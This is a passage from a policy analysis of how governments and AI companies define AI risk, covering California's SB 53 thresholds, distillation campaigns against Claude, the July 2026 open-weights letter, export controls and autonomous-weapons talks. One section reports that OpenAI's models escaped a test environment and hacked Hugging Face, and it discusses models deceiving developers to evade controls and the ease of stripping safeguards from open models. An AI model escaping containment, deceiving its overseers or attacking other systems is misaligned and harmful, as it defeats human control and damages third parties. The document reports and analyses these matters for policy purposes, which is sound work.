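If we count costs, it is much less convincing. SB 53 accepts a system card, the long document on capabilities and safety that a developer publishes with a new model, as a transparency report if it contains the required information. Anthropic already publishes these. A follower that the law has never covered would have to set up its reporting from nothing. In the terms of the earlier model, lowering the threshold changes Anthropic's payoff by

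$$\Delta = g\,n - r\,m$$

where *g* is the gain from each newly covered rival, *n* is the number of such rivals, *r* is the extra cost of reporting on one more Claude model, and *m* is the number of those models. With eight rivals, six models a year and an extra cost of $50,000 per model, Anthropic comes out ahead if each rival's burden is worth more than $37,500 a year to it. A company that already does the required work needs only a very small competitive benefit to prefer the lower threshold.

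A wish to burden rivals can explain Anthropic's request for a low threshold, but the explanation fits poorly with which rivals would be covered. With a size test like California's, most of the newly covered developers would be companies such as Meta, Nvidia and ByteDance, which would barely notice the expense. Mistral would notice the expense, but it would be exempt. The draft also required little of any developer. If Anthropic's aim was to raise rivals' costs, it would have made more sense to pair the low threshold with expensive duties or to drop the size test.

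The self-exemption account explains Anthropic's position on the duties well, but its position on the threshold poorly. If Anthropic had only wanted to limit its own costs, it should have defended the 10^26 threshold, which exempted most of its models, and it could have done so without anyone noticing. But the hard-to-use blocking power, the self-certified evaluators and the limits on state laws would all have protected it from stricter regulation. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against it than that the government would fail to enforce them on everyone.

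The belief account has the best evidence on the threshold itself. Until December, Anthropic knew that models near the frontier fell below lawmakers' threshold, and lawmakers did not. A company that believed those models were dangerous would want a lower threshold, while one that was merely calculating had good reason to stay quiet. Anthropic's request for a lower threshold is therefore stronger evidence of belief than most requests are. The disclosure is weaker evidence because it came seven weeks after the leak, when Anthropic was under pressure to defend its choice of 10^25.

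Anthropic may believe lawmakers should watch more models and also, given its conflict with the administration, want to make it hard for them to stop any.

Sacks's position is easier to predict from his interests. He invests in technology companies and would accept some rules for true frontier companies, which is what any follower should want under either the self-exemption or the rival-burden account. But someone who believed that smaller models were harmless would take the same position, and Sacks's argument about fixed costs is also economically correct.

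### The incident that SB 53 didn't cover

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California officials said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains how this could happen. It has four parts:

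1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury. In July, the models broke into another company, and no injury followed.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes. The hack was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or injury. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt.
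4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. This part comes closest, but escaping from a test environment doesn't necessarily involve deception, and the state would also have to find that the risk had risen.

A lower compute threshold would not have helped, because the definition of harm excluded the incident regardless of model size. The 2025 amendments may well have caused the problem, since they limited certain kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. Wiener now thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to report any autonomous behavior by a covered model, or serious failure of its controls, that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. It would probably have covered the hack, although developers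 could still have argued about whether the risk had increased.

A month later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the state's framework should "be amended to expand safeguards". *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI had opposed the law. The company would have to comply with whatever California added, so avoiding costs is a poor explanation unless it expected stricter rules anyway and hoped to influence them. It probably expected stricter rules after such a public failure.

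Newsom ordered a review in September, and the state published the results on 18 November. As the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes it, the report recommends that California:

- set baseline safety standards itself, for all AI companies, instead of letting each company write its own;
- require independent testing during training, development and deployment;
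- require reports on more kinds of incident, and verified plans for containing and shutting down models;
- gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- gain the power to cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors.

If legislators took "all" literally, the first recommendation would cover many more developers than a threshold of 10^26 or 10^25. Followers and startups would then be under the same baseline as OpenAI, an outcome Sacks says he fears from Anthropic's much milder draft. The shutdown power conflicts with that draft even more directly, because the draft would have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

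Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Jason Goldman advised on the report as outside experts. The first three are professors, two of whom have also worked on AI or science policy for the federal government, and Goldman once led products at Google and Twitter. None currently works for a developer, according to the state's descriptions. Their recommendations are stricter than anything Anthropic or OpenAI had asked for, which suggests that people who don't have to consider a company's costs can look at the same incidents and want considerably stricter rules.

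Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January 2027. A California law passed that year would normally take effect in January 2028. Legislators can make it take effect sooner by adding an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote.

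## Whether open models and distillation count as risks

The American compute thresholds apply equally whether a developer sells access to a model or gives the weights away. In 2026, companies and officials also argued about publishing a model's weights and training a model on a competitor's outputs, neither of which any threshold measures.

### What followers stand to lose

A developer with the fifth-best model will struggle to charge much for it, but may win many users by giving it away. In March 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission described open models as an alternative route to AI leadership for China. Cheap models spread through factories and logistics networks, which produce data for improving the next models. Many smaller companies start from weights that others have released. They would lose that starting point if a law defined open release as a risk, while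 the leaders, who keep their best models closed, would lose little. The EU's AI Act instead spares open-source models some paperwork.

Distillation helps a follower more directly. The follower can skip much of the work of producing good training data, though it can't copy the stronger model outright. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a Georgetown University center on security and technology, points out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the technique isn't inherently nefarious. Google distills its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and academics routinely distill commercial models for research.

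### The complaints about Chinese developers

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically (Taipei Times, 2026).

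Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave more detail. It described three campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
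| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic attributed the campaigns by matching internet addresses and request data, in some cases with help from other companies. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic published totals and descriptions rather than its logs, so outsiders can't check the attribution. But Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the House committee in April that Google and xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

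Toner found the evidence of distillation strong but thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. Anthropic wrote that their progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. There is some reason to doubt that distillation explains that much, since DeepSeek, the company American politicians mention most, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's own numbers.

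Even so, distillation is very cheap. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens (a guess), the three companies collected 32 billion tokens, which would cost about $480,000 at $15 per million. Training a model the size of the one behind DeepSeek's R1 on all of them once would take

$$6\times(37\times10^{9})\times(3.2\times10^{10})\approx 7.1\times10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

or about 0.2% of the compute in that model's original training run. So little extra compute would hardly ever push a model over a threshold. A leader that wants the law to cover distillation has to ask for it by name.

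Anthropic asked AI companies, cloud providers and policymakers for a coordinated response, and cited distillation as another reason to restrict chip exports. Anthropic and OpenAI both made the safety argument that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as building bioweapons. That's plausible, but a model trained from scratch may lack safeguards too. A regulator worried about safeguards could test the finished model regardless of how the developer trained it.

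Illicit distillation is also hard to define. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic considered the Chinese companies' use a breach of their terms of service because its purpose was to build competing models, according to Toner. If lawmakers adopted that standard, the leading companies could widen the legal definition by rewriting their contracts. Toner recommended measures, such as sharing information about misuse, that also help against other threats, and warned that policies aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good.

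### The open letter of July 2026

In mid-July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Within days, news organizations reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese systems (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026)). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using distillation to train K3 (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026)).

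On 24 July, 25 companies and groups published a letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, promoted it in his first post on X, though Willison credits Microsoft with coordinating it. The first signatories also included Meta, Mistral, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

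The letter reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models let organizations use AI without paying frontier prices, avoid depending on one supplier and inspect the models they run. It also defends distillation as a widely used technique and says "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" should deal with unlawful extraction.

Many of the signatories had money at stake. Most companies that run open models on their own machines don't have in-house chips like Google's or Amazon's, so they are natural customers for Nvidia. Replit, which builds coding tools on other companies' models, said in Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) that it would welcome some pressure on prices. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's closed frontier models, so Tom's Hardware is not quite right that none of the 25 signatories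 sells access to such a model.

OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the weekend. The day before it came out, Greg Brockman had told reporters that OpenAI believed in access and that "having more models is a good thing". Forlini suspects that OpenAI was also worried about officials deciding which models companies may offer. According to Webull, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said the world needed "a strong and secure open ecosystem" and that people had downloaded Google's open Gemma models more than 300 million times. He also wanted responsible standards for both open and closed models.

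OpenAI's signature is consistent with its request for a national framework to evaluate new models, since a company can want such a framework and still oppose premature restrictions. An OpenAI spokesperson made that request in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), published two days before the letter, and said that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness". The signature still looks like a reversal because the same article reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But the letter was vague enough that OpenAI gave up very little by signing it. By early August it had 235 signatories, by Willison's count.

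### Why Anthropic didn't sign

Dario Amodei answered on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that such a ban would protect companies like his from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

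Amodei wanted three other measures: tighter controls on chips going to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He accepted much of the letter, including its approach to distillation. He objected mainly to its claims about safety, because he doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

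David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Other critics found the company inconsistent. In June, an export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models, and it called the order disproportionate because other models had the same capability. The Next Web points out that the letter used much the same argument in July. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports the complaint that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books is poorly placed to criticize copying.

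The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that fear of capability "in the wrong state's hands" may be good American policy but isn't a safety argument. That seems too strict, since who controls a weapon affects how dangerous it is. But part of Anthropic's definition of AI risk does concern who has the model. Amodei openly says his main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and he thinks it doesn't matter whether that model has open weights.

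### Weights that nobody can recall

The letter concedes that a developer can't take back weights once it publishes them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace. The safety case against open release starts from these facts. Suppose testers miss a dangerous ability and someone discovers it a month after release. A closed developer can withdraw the model, which limits the public's exposure to a month. An open model stays in circulation until defenses catch up, which might take two years. The testers' mistake is equally likely in both cases, but its effects last 24 times as long with the open model.

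Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. The Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) say this would cost a few thousand dollars in computing for a recent model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American developer had found that this model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology also called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight release so far. The chairs cite public reports that someone who broke into several South Korean banks that autumn used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

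However, defenders also need capable models. After OpenAI's closed models hacked Hugging Face in July, the company tried to analyze the attack logs with commercial closed models, but they refused on security grounds. It used open models instead, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The incident also shows that closed weights don't guarantee control, although OpenAI could shut its models down. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem" for research, because scientists can study and modify open models much more freely.

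Whether open release helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on the harm. A company can often fix a software flaw within days of learning about it, so giving defenders the same tools as attackers may well help. Amodei gives the contrasting example of biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly while a vaccine takes years. So it makes little sense to define open release as dangerous in general. The objection that release is irreversible applies only to models with a seriously dangerous ability, and most lagging developers' models don't have one yet.

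Even a test that treats open and closed models alike would be harder for open developers to pass. A closed developer can show that its safeguards block dangerous requests, but anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, so its developer would have to show that the model is safe without them. The difference is justified, but it means that Amodei's neutral-sounding proposal would burden an open rival more than it would burden Anthropic.

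### Chinese models in American companies

The House chairs published their report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion program to replace it. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs' recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The chairs also want to penalize illicit distillation.

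The adopters' reasons were mostly practical. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, one of which handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, and the committees agreed that user data is much less likely to go directly to China when the models run on American servers. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months. That is inconvenient, but much less disruptive than replacing a telephone network.

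The chairs want American developers to offer open-weight models that can compete on price and performance, so they don't treat openness itself as the danger. American open models would reduce dependence on China, but anyone could strip the safeguards from one as easily as from a Chinese model. A government mainly worried about missing safeguards would be equally cautious about both.

### Business model or capability position

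Axios suggests that how a company makes money helps predict its view of open models. The three leaders can't test this, because all of them mainly sell closed models. Closed followers and open developers near the frontier are more informative:

| Case | Prediction from capability position | Prediction from business model | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta in July 2024, near the front and open | Warns about open release | Defends it | Defended it |
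| xAI by April 2026, behind and closed | Tolerates distillation | Complains about it | Complained |
| OpenAI and Google in July 2026, leading and closed | Don't sign the letter | Don't sign | Signed within days |
| Anthropic in July 2026, leading and closed | Supports a ban | Supports a ban | Opposed a ban, but didn't sign |

Business model is the better predictor in both cases where the predictions differ. But two cases aren't many, and xAI's has another explanation, since any company with a model worth copying has a reason to object. Signing the letter also doesn't distinguish closed followers from leaders well. Amazon and SpaceX, xAI's parent, weren't among the first 25 signatories, but both had signed by August, and Elon Musk endorsed the letter the day it appeared.

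Finer differences in business model explain some of the split among the leaders. Google has the open-weight Gemma models, and OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, so restrictions on open weights could affect their products. Anthropic has no comparable open models and depends more heavily on selling access to closed ones. Business interest alone should have led it to support a ban on its cheapest competitors, or at least to keep quiet, but it opposed a ban. This is only weak evidence of sincere belief, because the measures it preferred on chips and distillation would slow down the same Chinese companies. Its request for mandatory testing is better evidence, since that would cover Claude as well.

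Whether a company leads or lags may still matter indirectly, by influencing its choice of business model. In January 2025, just after DeepSeek had narrowed OpenAI's lead, Sam Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness (Fortune, 2025), and the company released open models that summer. Chinese developers may be moving in the other direction. As their models have improved, some have introduced licenses that require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House chairs, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. If Moonshot took the lead and then closed its best model, its views on the danger of open weights might soon change too.

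## Whether governments' definitions follow national position

Governments have positions in the AI race too. The United States leads, China follows, and most countries have no developer near the frontier. Governments also have armies, consumers and allies to think about, so their motives are more mixed than a company's. Even so, each definition of AI risk burdens some countries more than others, and the burden may tend to fall on countries other than the one that proposed it.

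### Power and market size

The political scientist Stephen Krasner studied how states divided radio frequencies and satellite orbits in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). Two neighboring countries gain from agreeing on frequencies, because otherwise their signals interfere. If one plan is worth 3 to the first country and 2 to the second, the values are reversed under another plan, and no agreement is worth nothing to either, both countries want an agreement but disagree about which plan to adopt.

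Krasner argued that power usually settles such disputes. For example, developing countries wanted orbital slots reserved for them, while the United States, which could already launch satellites, preferred to assign slots first come, first served. Powerful states mostly did as they pleased when they didn't need anyone's cooperation, as with photographing other countries from space.

Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) emphasizes market size instead. A government that adopts a foreign standard has to change the rules for its whole economy, and in return its companies get easier access to the foreign market. Suppose the change costs 1% of the home market and the access is worth 3% of the foreign one. A government then adopts the foreign standard if

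$$\frac{M_{\text{home}}}{M_{\text{foreign}}}<\frac{0.03}{0.01}=3$$

A country with a market of 2 would adjust to one with a market of 10, but not the reverse. On this view, the EU can shape AI rules without having any of the best models.

Both theories mainly explain who gets their way. Predicting what a government will ask for also requires assuming something about its interests. A leading country has technology to withhold, so it is likely to define the danger as that technology reaching its rivals. A country far behind has little to withhold and is likely to worry more about being cut off from other countries' technology. Any country with an advanced army is likely to prefer a definition of dangerous weapons that excludes its own.

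### The American rule on model weights

The US Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Companies would have needed a license to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule also limited exports of advanced chips. Eighteen close allies had easy access, China and Russia could expect refusals, and most other countries, including Poland, got quotas. The department said it was concerned that hostile governments would use advanced models for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and military operations.

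Anyone could still publish a model's weights. The rule also left out closed models weaker than the best open one, so its coverage would have shrunk as open models improved. Washington gave up little control through these exemptions at the time, since the largest Llama 3.1 model had used well under half of 10^26 FLOP.

American laboratories already guard their weights closely, so this part of the rule required little of them beyond care about where they hosted their models. The chip quotas mattered much more to other countries and to Nvidia, which campaigned against the rule. All this is consistent with a leading country trying to stay ahead, but a government sincerely worried about an enemy's bioweapons might have written much the same rule.

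The withdrawal fits less well. According to *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026), the department announced within four months that it would rescind the framework, calling it burdensome for industry and damaging to diplomatic relations. The United States was still ahead in AI, but it had a new president who cared more about selling chips.

In June 2026 the department took a blunter approach and barred foreigners from using two AI models, according to a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government. The order led Anthropic to switch off both models, and the bulletin for 6 July lists the order as withdrawn. Naming specific models avoids disputes over thresholds, but much of the immediate burden fell on a leading American developer, so the order seems an odd way to protect America's lead.

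### China's list of 23 AI technologies

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published their own draft list of export controls. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports 23 additions in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. China dominates solar manufacturing, so the list includes a field where it clearly leads. Chinese analysts told the newspaper that the country once relied on imported technology and now exports it as well, so it has to keep core technologies from leaving. They come close to saying that the definition of a risky export depends on national position.

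The draft reportedly has three thresholds for large models. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) takes them from a post by an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. Meeting any one of them is enough, according to the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). The numbers could still change, since the draft left the threshold to the final version, according to *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA* (Saillofest, 2026).

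| | United States, January 2025 | China, October 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Models restricted | Closed models above 10^26 operations | Models above 10^26 operations, above 2 trillion parameters, or in the world's top ten |
| Weights already public | Exempt | Exempt |
| Access through an app or programming interface | Not covered | Not covered |
| How the country's best developers release models | Mostly closed | Mostly open |

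The draft would also ban exports of models trained on what China classifies as core data, and of high-performance agents built mainly for defense, core government work or critical infrastructure. It could restrict an agent for its planning ability alone if the agent can break a task into 20 or more steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of them.

The exemption for public technology largely determines which developers the draft constrains. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters, 荣 writes, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The open versions of Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek would be exempt because anyone can already download them. Of the four, only ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, would face real limits. The American exemption covered no well-known model above the threshold. The Chinese one covers most of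 them, which suits a country whose companies win foreign users by giving models away.

The draft would still restrict transfers of technology that isn't public. A company would need permission to sell such technology, license it abroad, install it on a foreign customer's machines or come under foreign control. 荣 connects this to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to be bought by Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered the parties to cancel the deal. The people most constrained are therefore Chinese founders and investors who want to sell to foreigners.

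The commerce ministry gave safety as a reason. Its spokesperson said AI that writes and alters malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure, and that AI must remain under human control. This concern is probably at least partly sincere. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing, so a rival's model seems to have influenced what China considers dangerous.

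But the ministry also promised to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced. A model that can attack a power grid is still dangerous after ten better models come out, although it might lose its commercial value. Unlike the ban on malware generators, which looks like a definition of danger, the top-ten test looks more like a definition of a national asset.

Companies helped shape the draft. The spokesperson said the ministries had listened to the main companies beforehand, and two lawyers involved in the consultations said some of the AI criteria changed after the first version, according to Stan. The CCTV-linked account added that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". If developers must register before they publish a powerful new model, the government gets a chance to object, even when approval is automatic.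 Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in a July speech, and concludes that China hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

### Whether money steers controls toward compute

Gupta and Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, think the diffusion rule was easy to abandon because officials had never defined the harm they wanted to prevent. Biden's 2023 executive order mentioned biological weapons and cyberattacks, but its reporting duties depended on training compute. They argue that once a rule is based on compute, the debate turns to chips, investment and trade deals, and officials can renegotiate the threshold whenever priorities change. They use the term "LLM Mirage" for the underlying belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into it.

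Small models can be dangerous. Ukraine's army uses models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on hardware about a fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200 chip. Someone in China assembled a dataset for training a model to recognize the radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. A compute threshold near 10^26 operations would cover neither case. These examples don't quite refute the diffusion rule, because the rule also addressed concerns about general-purpose models that could help with many kinds of attack, and the United States has separate export controls on military targeting software.

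If compute-based controls serve the companies that own the infrastructure, as the economic part of the argument claims, those companies should defend them, but Nvidia fought the diffusion rule and welcomed its end. In December 2025 the Trump administration let approved Chinese customers buy H200 chips in return for a share of the revenue, which Gupta and Reddie cite as further evidence of drift. Both episodes show commercial interests loosening controls on compute, which isn't evidence that those interests caused officials to choose compute as the thing to control. Gupta and Reddie themselves give a simpler reason for that choice, that officials can count chips and inspect shipments.

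Cloud companies and model developers may have different interests from Nvidia. According to the paper, a large laboratory can afford secure facilities and reporting staff more easily than a small one. But the 10^26 FLOP threshold covered hardly any small laboratories.

Gupta and Reddie propose a definition of AI weaponization that ignores compute. A system would count if someone deliberately used it to do physical, digital or psychological harm, or to gain an asymmetric advantage over an enemy. It would also count if it could already do these things, or make them much easier for somebody else. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers some support for the idea that such a definition might last. Since 1997 it has defined chemical weapons largely by their purpose, while also listing particular chemicals for inspectors, and it has survived in a world with a huge chemical industry.

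The paper's own definition seems too broad to be as durable. Its part about asymmetric advantage would apply to military logistics, so it could cover software that schedules spare parts for an air force. China's draft also gives reason for caution, because it includes capability tests and bans on particular uses, much as the paper recommends, and still protects commercially valuable technology.

### Autonomous weapons

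Negotiations on autonomous weapons are a cleaner test, because few companies' sales depend on the wording and the armies' interests are fairly clear. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In April 2018 China told the other governments it supported banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. It argued that such weapons would make war easier to start and couldn't reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians.

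Its position paper gave five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

1. They are lethal.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
4. They kill and injure regardless of conditions and targets.
5. They learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what humans expect.

A drone that finds and destroys tanks by itself, but returns when its operator recalls it, doesn't meet the third test and probably doesn't meet the fourth. Few commanders would want a weapon they couldn't call off, so if a weapon has to meet all five tests to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing that armies were developing.

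| Government | Weapons meant | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | Those with the five characteristics above | A ban on use |
| United States, since 2012 | Those that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator | Its own military policy, and no treaty |
| United Kingdom, 2017 | Those able to understand a commander's higher-level intent | No new treaty |
| Austria, Brazil and Chile, 2018 | Those without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets | A binding treaty |

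The American definition is far broader than the Chinese one and covers the tank-hunting drone. Pentagon policy allows these weapons, but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and review by senior officials. American diplomats argued that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and save civilians. China's rule is stricter but covers very few weapons, so both countries kept the weapons they were likely to build.

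The British definition went further by requiring a machine to understand a commander's intent, which no machine of the time could do. In 2018, a House of Lords committee criticized the definition for differing from those of other governments.

Most states that wanted a treaty had few autonomous weapons to give up. Costa Rica, an early supporter of a ban, has no army. The convention works by consensus, so the military powers could block a treaty without persuading anyone, much like Krasner's satellite owners. In December 2023, the General Assembly voted on asking the UN to collect governments' views. The United States was among the 152 states in favor, Russia and India were among the four against, and China abstained. India's vote shows that a country can trail in AI and still have a large army that wants to avoid limits on its weapons.

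Pakistan fits the pattern less well. It called for a ban as early as 2013, even though it has built its own armed drones. Sincere humanitarian concern may explain this, but so may India's much larger military budget, because India would probably lose more from a ban than Pakistan would.

### When the risk is being left out

Countries with no frontier developer often describe a different danger: that they will have to accept AI made elsewhere or do without it. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries. It called for help with skills, infrastructure and access, and for a non-discriminatory business environment.

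China drafted that resolution, and more than 140 states co-sponsored it. China is far ahead of most of them in AI, but it trails the United States and depends on American-designed chips, so it would benefit from a norm against excluding countries. Its 2026 draft continues the policy by promising easier exports for cooperation within the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. This promise is in tension with a list that restricts the ten best models, although the exemption for open weights removes much of the conflict. The United States had led a resolution in March 2024 on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for development, which also passed without a vote. Neither resolution covered military AI.

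India made access a central theme when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, had concentrated on severe risks from frontier models. In New Delhi, the organizers gave similar prominence to safety, jobs, inclusion, science and sharing AI resources. The United States and China both endorsed the final declaration, which was easy to accept because it was voluntary. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI.

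There are reasons to worry about exclusion from AI besides a country's position. In a district hospital with no radiologist, a mediocre model that reads X-rays could save more lives than a perfect treaty on superintelligence. In *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026) call access to computing power India's major constraint and want the country to use the smallest model that can do each job. They argue that this would let India keep the ability to inspect, adapt and run its own systems. The paper is an academic proposal from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and doesn't represent the government's position. It acknowledges help from Claude and Perplexity, two American products, which is an example of the dependence it describes.

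Gupta and Reddie make the stronger claim that compute thresholds become a barrier to local innovation in poorer countries. This is plausible for the chip quotas in the diffusion rule, but much less so for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because a Kenyan startup training a small Swahili model will never come near it. They are more convincing on surveillance tools. Governments in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America import systems that can misidentify people or help suppress dissent, and these systems don't need frontier models either.

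Still, countries far behind in AI don't define risk only as exclusion. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the 2023 Bletchley declaration, which warned of potentially catastrophic harm from the most capable models. They may have signed mainly to take part in the discussions, but signing had no downside for them and they had no developer to protect, so there is no particular reason to doubt their sincerity.

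### Governments that bind their own developers

South Korea's AI law is roughly what we would expect from a country that trails in AI. The law, in force since January 2026, limits its safety duties for the most powerful models to those trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. No Korean developer was known to have reached that level when the government chose it.

The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower than the US one, and it covered Mistral, a French developer, within weeks of the political deal on the AI Act. France, Germany and Italy had argued for much lighter rules, as their national positions would predict, but got only part of what they wanted. Drezner's theory explains why the EU could regulate companies based elsewhere, since Europe is too large a market for OpenAI or Google to abandon. It doesn't explain why the EU wanted to regulate them. A cynical explanation is that the burden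 fell mostly on American developers at first.

But the same law restricts European governments too. It forbids police from using live facial recognition in public places, except in certain serious cases, and bans scoring people by their social behavior. Those rules do not hurt foreign competitors, so they are better evidence that European lawmakers believed in their broad definition of harm. However, the law exempts AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

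The United States and China have also accepted a few common limits. They agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a communications channel for incidents involving advanced AI, AsiaOne reports. Neither had to give up a model or a weapon it wanted, and an accidental war would be a disaster for both.

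## Choosing what to measure and where to draw the line

Any measure lawmakers choose will favor some developers. A good one tracks the danger, can be checked by outsiders and doesn't go out of date within a year or two. Which developers it favors also matters, because the companies it burdens will keep lobbying against it.

| Measure | Does it track danger? | Can outsiders check it? | How fast does it go out of date? | Whom does it favor? |
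|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, among models trained around the same time | Partly, from chip and data-center records | Fast | Efficient developers and those that distill |
| Capability tests | Best, for the dangers someone tests | Yes, with access and skilled testers | Slowly, though individual tests wear out | Developers of weak models, however large |
| Pretraining loss | Partly; it misses reinforcement learning | Only with access to the model before reinforcement learning | Slowly as training gets cheaper, faster as reinforcement learning improves | Developers that rely on reinforcement learning |
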